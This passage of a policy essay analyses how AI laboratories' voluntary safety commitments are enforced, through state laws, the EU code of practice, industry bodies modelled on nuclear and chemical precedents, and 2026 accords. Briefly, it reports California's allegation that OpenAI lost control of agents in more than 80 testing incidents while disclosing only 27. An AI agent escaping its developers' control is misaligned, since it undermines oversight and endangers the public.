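| Anthropic's 2025 safeguards | Computing power and some refused requests | As long as the filters run | Followed, with one requirement eased |
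| Anthropic's military limits | Government business, and possibly contractors' | No fixed end | Kept under direct pressure |
| Google's weapons pledge | Defense contracts | Every year from 2018 | Dropped after almost seven years |

Short, reversible sacrifices seem easier to bear. OpenAI could restart a training run whenever it chose, and it remained among the leading laboratories despite a few weeks' delay. Google's pledge meant giving up potential business every year, with no end date. But the company keeping a commitment often decides how long the sacrifice lasts. OpenAI ended the pause after judging its own safeguards, so the pause may have been short because the problem was solved or because the company did not want to wait any longer. The published evidence gives some support to both explanations.

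Outsiders could not watch OpenAI's training runs, and they learned of the first pause from the company afterwards. The announcement earned OpenAI public credit, including from Helen Toner, one of the directors who had voted to dismiss Altman in 2023. Announcing a sacrifice helps a company's reputation much more than quietly spending more on monitoring every month, so a commitment to monitoring may be easier to trim.

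Anthropic accepted a large, open-ended risk to keep its military limits, which makes it the exception to the idea that laboratories can bear only short-term sacrifices. But none of these sacrifices would have stopped a company from building the most capable models it could. A pause commitment is meant for a situation where a laboratory holds back its best model for many months while a close rival sells an equally capable one, and there is no clear public case of a laboratory doing this.

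## Laws and shared standards for AI laboratories

A laboratory that pauses alone loses ground to every rival that keeps working. It would lose much less if all laboratories had to pause under the same conditions. In the earlier example of four firms, a firm earns 77 if it is the only one to keep the norm and 95 if all four do.

A voluntary norm can become binding on every firm if a legislature writes it into law, or if the industry sets up a body that inspects its members and punishes those that break the rules. By December 2026, three American states and the European Union had adopted rules for the most powerful AI models, while the leading laboratories were still discussing an industry body.

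### What the state laws require

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's *SB 53* on September 29, 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026. Its main requirements apply to companies that earn more than $500 million a year and have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. These companies must write, publish and follow a safety framework, publish a report with each new model, and tell the state about critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. A company that breaks these rules or its own framework risks a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, according to an analysis for the California Legislature.

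Legislators had weakened the bill before it passed. Another analysis for the California Legislature records that they cut the maximum penalty from $10 million and limited some kinds of reportable incident to those that actually caused harm. They also let companies withhold risk assessments of internally used models from the public. The law firm Steptoe notes in *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act* that the law left out the shutdown switch and independent audits included in earlier proposals.

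New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. It resembles California's law but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident and lets a new office in New York's financial regulator write further rules (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). Developers must explain in detail how they will "handle" risks, while California's law uses the softer word "approach" (Route Fifty, *Hochul signs watered down AI regs*, 2025). The final version cut the penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones (Morrison Foerster, *New York Amends the RAISE Act*).

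Illinois adopted SB 315 in July 2026, and it takes effect at the start of 2027. The same law firm's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes it as the first state law to require yearly independent audits of large developers, starting in 2028.

These penalties are small for the companies they apply to. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic took in $1 million about every 16 minutes. A court can find several violations, and a public finding would hurt a company's reputation, but the fine alone would not persuade a leading laboratory to delay a major model by even a day.

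### Keeping a promise and reaching a level of safety

California and New York mostly require AI developers to publish their own safety rules and follow them, but neither state sets how safe a model has to be.

Suppose two laboratories test their models on the same set of dangerous biology tasks. The first has promised to hold back any model that completes at least 10 percent of them until the model has stronger safeguards. The second has set its limit at 60 percent. Each builds a model that completes 40 percent and releases it with ordinary safeguards. The first laboratory has broken its framework and may owe a penalty, while the second has not broken the law, although its model is just as dangerous.

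The laws turn several voluntary practices into duties. When xAI released Grok 4 without the customary model report, it broke its own promise but no law, whereas a developer that did the same today would break California's law. California also requires a company to publish its reasons for any material change to its framework, which makes the silent changes that Zhu found riskier. But the developer still chooses the danger threshold, the strength of the safeguards behind it, and whether to promise a pause.

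Requiring a laboratory to follow its own framework can also discourage ambitious promises. Children's websites faced a similar incentive in the 1990s, when the FTC could act against a site that violated its privacy policy but not against a site that had none. OpenAI and Anthropic now set out their legal duties in documents separate from their main frameworks. There may be ordinary legal reasons for this, but the separation could also leave the strictest promises in the documents that a state would find hardest to enforce.

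The bill New York's legislature originally passed in 2025 barred a developer from releasing a model that would create an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". The final text, published by the New York State Senate, repealed that version and replaced it with one that dropped the ban and focused on transparency.

Lawmakers had a defensible reason to let developers set the limits. Nobody yet knows which test result shows that a model could help a real attacker, and a threshold written into law in 2026 might be useless by 2028. A legislature could let an expert agency set the threshold, as Congress does with many safety standards, but someone would have to build an agency that can judge the models.

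### The European code of practice

The European Union comes closer to requiring a pause. Its AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks. Those duties began on August 2, 2025, and the Act's timetable gave the European Commission the power to fine developers a year later. A fine can reach 3 percent of a company's worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Anthropic, 3 percent would be nearly $1 billion.

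The Commission published a code of practice in July 2025 to explain how developers could meet these duties. Signing is voluntary, but a company that follows the code can use it to show that it complies with the Act, much as COPPA's safe harbors let websites rely on an approved program. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed in 2025. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. A company that refuses must still show in some other way that it complies with the Act.

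Under the safety chapter, a developer must define in advance which risks it will accept and proceed with a model only if the risks meet that definition. This amounts to a commitment to pause if they don't, enforceable by a large fine. The developer writes the definition, but the Commission can challenge it. California's attorney general has no clear power to do so under SB 53.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | EU code and AI Act |
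|---|---|---|---|
| Publish or submit a framework | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Time to report an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Independent evaluation | Not required | Not required | Required, with exceptions |
| Who sets the risk limit | Developer | Developer | Developer, subject to the Commission |
| Must stop if the limit is passed | Only if its framework requires it | Only if its framework requires it | Yes |
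| Largest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million |

### California's suit against OpenAI

General consumer law can also give a voluntary promise some force. On November 16, 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the July break-in at Hugging Face. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the complaint relies on the state's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids deceptive business practices, and public nuisance law. Neither law is specific to AI.

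California Attorney General Rob Bonta alleges that OpenAI's promises about safety were deceptive. According to the complaint, the company acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. His office's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) also accuses OpenAI of leaving the public to "bear the cost of protecting themselves" from its experiments. This accusation reflects the usual economic argument for liability, that a company takes more care when it has to pay for the harm it does to outsiders.

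OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the suit singled out one company for a problem every major laboratory has identified, and that OpenAI had published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards (Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). The first point is fair, but it doesn't address the charge about disclosure. No court has yet ruled on either.

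The state wants $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and the company. The total depends on what a court counts as a violation. Eighty incidents would come to $400,000, but if the court instead counted each person misled, and OpenAI had misled a million Californians, the total would be $5 billion. The state also wants any profits from the alleged violations and an order to change OpenAI's practices, which could matter more than the money.

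As in the FTC's case against GeoCities, a competitor that had promised nothing would be harder to sue for deception. The nuisance claim does not depend on a promise, so if it succeeds, it could apply even to laboratories with the vaguest frameworks.

### Nuclear operators after Three Mile Island

Industry bodies have sometimes done what a regulator could not easily do alone. The best American example began with the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania on March 28, 1979, when a valve stuck open and part of the reactor's core melted. A similar valve had stuck open eighteen months earlier at Davis-Besse, an Ohio plant with a reactor from the same manufacturer. Staff there stopped the leak in time, but nobody passed the lesson on to the operators in Pennsylvania.

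Before the end of the year, the companies that ran America's nuclear plants founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). It gathers reports of faults, including near misses, and circulates the lessons. It also inspects each plant about every two years, using teams that include staff from other companies' plants.

In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), Joseph Rees describes how the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations slowly gained authority. At first, managers could ignore its recommendations. It then began grading plants and revealing the grades at private meetings of chief executives, so the head of a badly run company had to hear the result in front of the others. The industry's mutual insurer made membership a condition of coverage and considered the grades when setting premiums. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which could close a plant, reinforced both pressures.

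Peach Bottom, another Pennsylvania plant, shows how much the institute depended on that last threat. INPO had criticized the plant for years with little result. In March 1987 the NRC shut it down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. Peer pressure worked only after the shutdown. INPO's president sent the owner's board a scathing assessment of its management, and the company's two most senior executives soon left.

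The industry's record improved, with unplanned automatic shutdowns falling from about seven per reactor in 1980 to about one by the mid-1990s. INPO was not solely responsible, because the NRC tightened its own rules after the accident and operators were also gaining experience. INPO and NRC inspections still missed damage at Davis-Besse, where workers found in 2002 that acid had eaten through nearly the whole thickness of the reactor vessel's steel lid.

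Nuclear companies also had an unusually strong reason to cooperate. Another meltdown at any plant might have ended nuclear power across the country, so each company's future depended on the worst-run plant. They also rarely competed with one another, since most were regional monopolies that could recover much of their safety spending through customers' bills. The commission that investigated the Deepwater Horizon oil spill pointed to this difference between the nuclear and oil industries in 2011, when it considered a similar institute for oil drilling. AI laboratories are also exposed to one another's accidents, as the reaction to the Hugging Face break-in showed, but they compete fiercely for the same customers.

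### Responsible Care in the chemical industry

The chemical industry tried self-regulation without most of these supports. In December 1984 a leak from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. In 1988 the main American trade association, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, adopted the Responsible Care program and made participation a condition of membership. Companies pledged to follow codes on matters such as pollution, transport and accident prevention. But they assessed their own progress, no outsider checked it, and the association did not expel companies that fell behind.

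Andrew King and Michael Lenox tested the results in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000). They used data from 1987 to 1996 from the federal Toxics Release Inventory, to which factories must report their emissions. They weighted the emissions by toxicity, because a pound of one chemical can do far more harm than a pound of another. They then compared each plant's emissions with those expected of a plant its size in the same industry, and combined the plants' results into a score for each company.

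Companies that joined the program tended to pollute more than non-members of similar size in the same industry. Pollution fell across the industry during these years, so members could truthfully report progress. But King and Lenox found that members improved more slowly than non-members. They argue that poor performers could join, benefit from the program's reputation and change little, because membership required almost nothing of them.

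The comparison is limited because companies chose whether to join Responsible Care, so members may have differed from non-members in ways the data did not capture. The program may also have helped non-members by spreading better methods. But Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger supported the finding in 2013 with a different statistical approach. They estimated that plants in the program released about 16 percent more toxicity-weighted pollution than comparable plants outside it.

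In a companion study, the same two economists found that the program had substantially reduced accidents. Explosions and leaks lead to investigations, lawsuits and news coverage, whereas slightly higher emissions may go unnoticed for years. Plausibly, the program helped companies prevent the failures that outsiders would have punished, though the economists did not test this directly.

Sanctions also affect which companies join an industry program. In 2003, Lenox and Jennifer Nash compared four trade associations' programs and found that a forestry program that had expelled members tended to attract cleaner companies, while Responsible Care, the chemical industry's program, did not. The chemical association later required members to have outside auditors certify their management systems.

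### The calls for a slowdown in September 2026

After the summer's incidents, AI's leaders themselves asked for shared limits. In September 2026, Elon Musk, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, all said that AI development needed to slow down, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). An Anthropic researcher had just resigned, warning of the danger to humanity.

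Amodei set out steps in rising order of difficulty. Laboratories would first give outside evaluators "employee-like access", with office space, badges and company laptops. Governments would then help laboratories agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. The hardest step was an international limit on how fast AI systems could build improved versions of themselves. Anthropic committed to giving evaluators this access without waiting for its rivals, and Altman said OpenAI would do the same.

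Resident evaluators would have some advantages over INPO's visiting teams because they could watch a training run as it happened. Amodei's promise covered access, but an evaluator who objects to a release can't stop it unless the company or a law grants that power.

### A standards body, a White House accord and the Paris Call

Three wider proposals followed the same summer. Citing CNN, Rubio-Licht (2026) reported in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were already discussing a standards body that would test advanced models before release. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had proposed one in July, modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). FINRA is a private body, but its power comes from federal law and a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, supervises it. Most American brokerages that deal with the public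 must belong to FINRA, so an expelled firm loses that business.

At the end of September, six companies signed the White House's Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. They agreed to monitor their models' abilities and alignment, give the responsible staff enough authority, undergo independent assessment, and have a board committee review the results. President Trump called the agreement "morally binding", but the White House announced no means of enforcing it (Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). Trump said the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA could deal with misuse, but did not mention the FTC, which has enforced most of the privacy promises described earlier.

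In December the signers accepted deadlines of December 31 for hiring an auditor and forming a safety team, and January 31, 2027, for having minimum internal standards in place. They would only "aim" to have the board committee meet by then, according to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

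The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, signed on November 9, is broader and looser. Developers promise to disclose known risks, support outside evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and share information about serious incidents. They also promise to have a way of shutting a model down, even during training, but the Call specifies no circumstances in which they must use it.

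The list of signers of the 2026 Paris declaration on AI safety and security changed within a day. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments and ten companies. By the next day, the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) listed nine governments and nine companies, adding the United Kingdom, Japan and Sierra Leone and omitting Sakana AI. The Dutch text also adds "verification" to the subjects on which the signers want quick results. Google, Meta, China and the United States had not signed, according to Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026), and the French safety group CeSIA complained that the declaration was too weak.

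| | Who has signed | Who checks | What a breach costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standards body | Nobody yet; Anthropic, Google and OpenAI are discussing it | The body's own testers | Undecided |
| Joint Commitment | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX (which owns xAI) | An auditor each company hires, and a committee of its board | No stated penalty |
| Paris Call | Nine governments and nine companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI | Outside evaluators in some cases | No stated penalty |

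As written, the two signed agreements look more like early Responsible Care than like INPO. No insurer has tied its premiums to them, and a company can't lose a license for ignoring them. They improve on Responsible Care in one way, by both providing for some outside checking from the start.

The value of such an audit depends on who chooses and pays the auditor. In an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, Esther Duflo and colleagues (2013) studied factories that chose and paid their own pollution auditors. For a random half of the factories, the researchers instead assigned the auditors, paid them from a central fund and had others recheck some of their readings. Those auditors were about 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a plant met the pollution standard, and the factories they audited cut pollution. Under the Joint Commitment, companies choose and pay their own auditors,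 the arrangement that worked worse in Gujarat. The six companies could fix this cheaply by paying into a common fund and letting someone else assign the auditors.

Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Rubio-Licht that outside testers can't change a company's behavior without agreed measurements and a duty for the company to fix what the testers find. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill in the House of Representatives that OpenAI supports, would at least require outside evaluators.

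There is a case for starting with a weak agreement. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, welcomes the White House accord as a path to self-regulation but notes unanswered questions. INPO's grades also meant little in its first years. And a signed promise may gain legal force later, since California is already treating OpenAI's public statements about safety as evidence of deception. But a regulator backed INPO from its first day, while the White House accord's task force has no stated power to punish anyone. The task force did tell laboratories in October to report incidents, warning that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*).

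### Antitrust law and control by the largest firms

AI laboratories that agree to limit the pace of new models may be breaking antitrust law, because such an agreement among competitors restricts what customers can buy. The government made a similar complaint about the broadcasters' caps on advertising minutes, and their association dropped the caps before any court had decided whether they were legal. The risk of a case could also be enough to deter laboratories from agreeing to slow down.

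The antitrust risk depends on what the companies agree on. Shared tests and incident reports leave each company free to compete, and American courts generally judge such standards by weighing their benefits against the harm to competition. An agreement to limit the pace of development carries much more risk. Altman said in September that OpenAI did not need to wait for an antitrust exemption before working on safety, which is right about testing but less clearly right about limits on pace. Congress could remove the doubt by exempting an agreement or by putting a federal agency in charge of it, as it did with FINRA.

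A standards body can also serve the interests of its largest members. In 1980, American makers of steel conduit, the tubing that protects electrical wires, learned that a fire-safety association was about to approve plastic conduit. They paid for more than 200 people to join the association and vote against the proposal, which lost by four votes. The Supreme Court held in 1988, in *Allied Tube v. Indian Head*, that the leading steel conduit company could be liable under antitrust law. Antitrust law makes cooperation risky, but it also gives smaller firms a remedy when others cooperate to exclude them.

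Leading AI laboratories could do something similar by requiring tests that only they can afford. The state laws reduce this danger by placing their heavier duties on companies with more than $500 million in revenue, but small companies, which those duties don't cover, can also build dangerous models. Critics worry more about the opposite kind of capture. If the six signers write their own "minimum internal standards", they have a strong incentive to set the minimum at what they already do. Giving independent members a majority of the votes would help, provided the body could also afford its own technical staff.

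### Rivals abroad and opposition in Washington

A rule that binds only American companies may let Chinese ones take the lead. Anthropic used the same argument, about companies rather than countries, to justify dropping its pause. The argument is stronger the longer and more burdensome the pause. It is weak against light duties, such as publishing a framework or reporting an incident within three days, because these do not make a laboratory lose its lead.

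Some of the laws also reach foreign developers. The RAISE Act applies to any developer that makes a sufficiently powerful model available in New York, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), and the EU's rules likewise apply to models made available in the European market. A state can enforce such rules against a company with customers and bank accounts there, but it can do much less about a model whose weights anyone can download. On limits that would slow AI development, Amodei argues that going from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" progress would give up little advantage. That holds only if the leading country is comfortably ahead, and he accepts that China's cooperation would be hard to secure.

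The federal government opposes binding rules at home as well. In June 2026 Trump created a voluntary review in which security agencies examine new models but cannot block their release (Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026)). Duball reports that the president still opposed federal legislation in September and that Congress was at an impasse. House Speaker Mike Johnson said advances in the technology had made a House task force's earlier proposals obsolete.

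Federal pressure on states not to regulate AI has had less effect than intended. An executive order in late 2025 threatened to withhold broadband funds from states that regulated AI, according to Government Technology, yet New York finished its law three months later and Illinois followed in July. The threat may partly explain why New York moved closer to California's weaker version. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so a developer that breaks its own framework in California can still owe a penalty unless Congress overrides the states or a court strikes their laws down.
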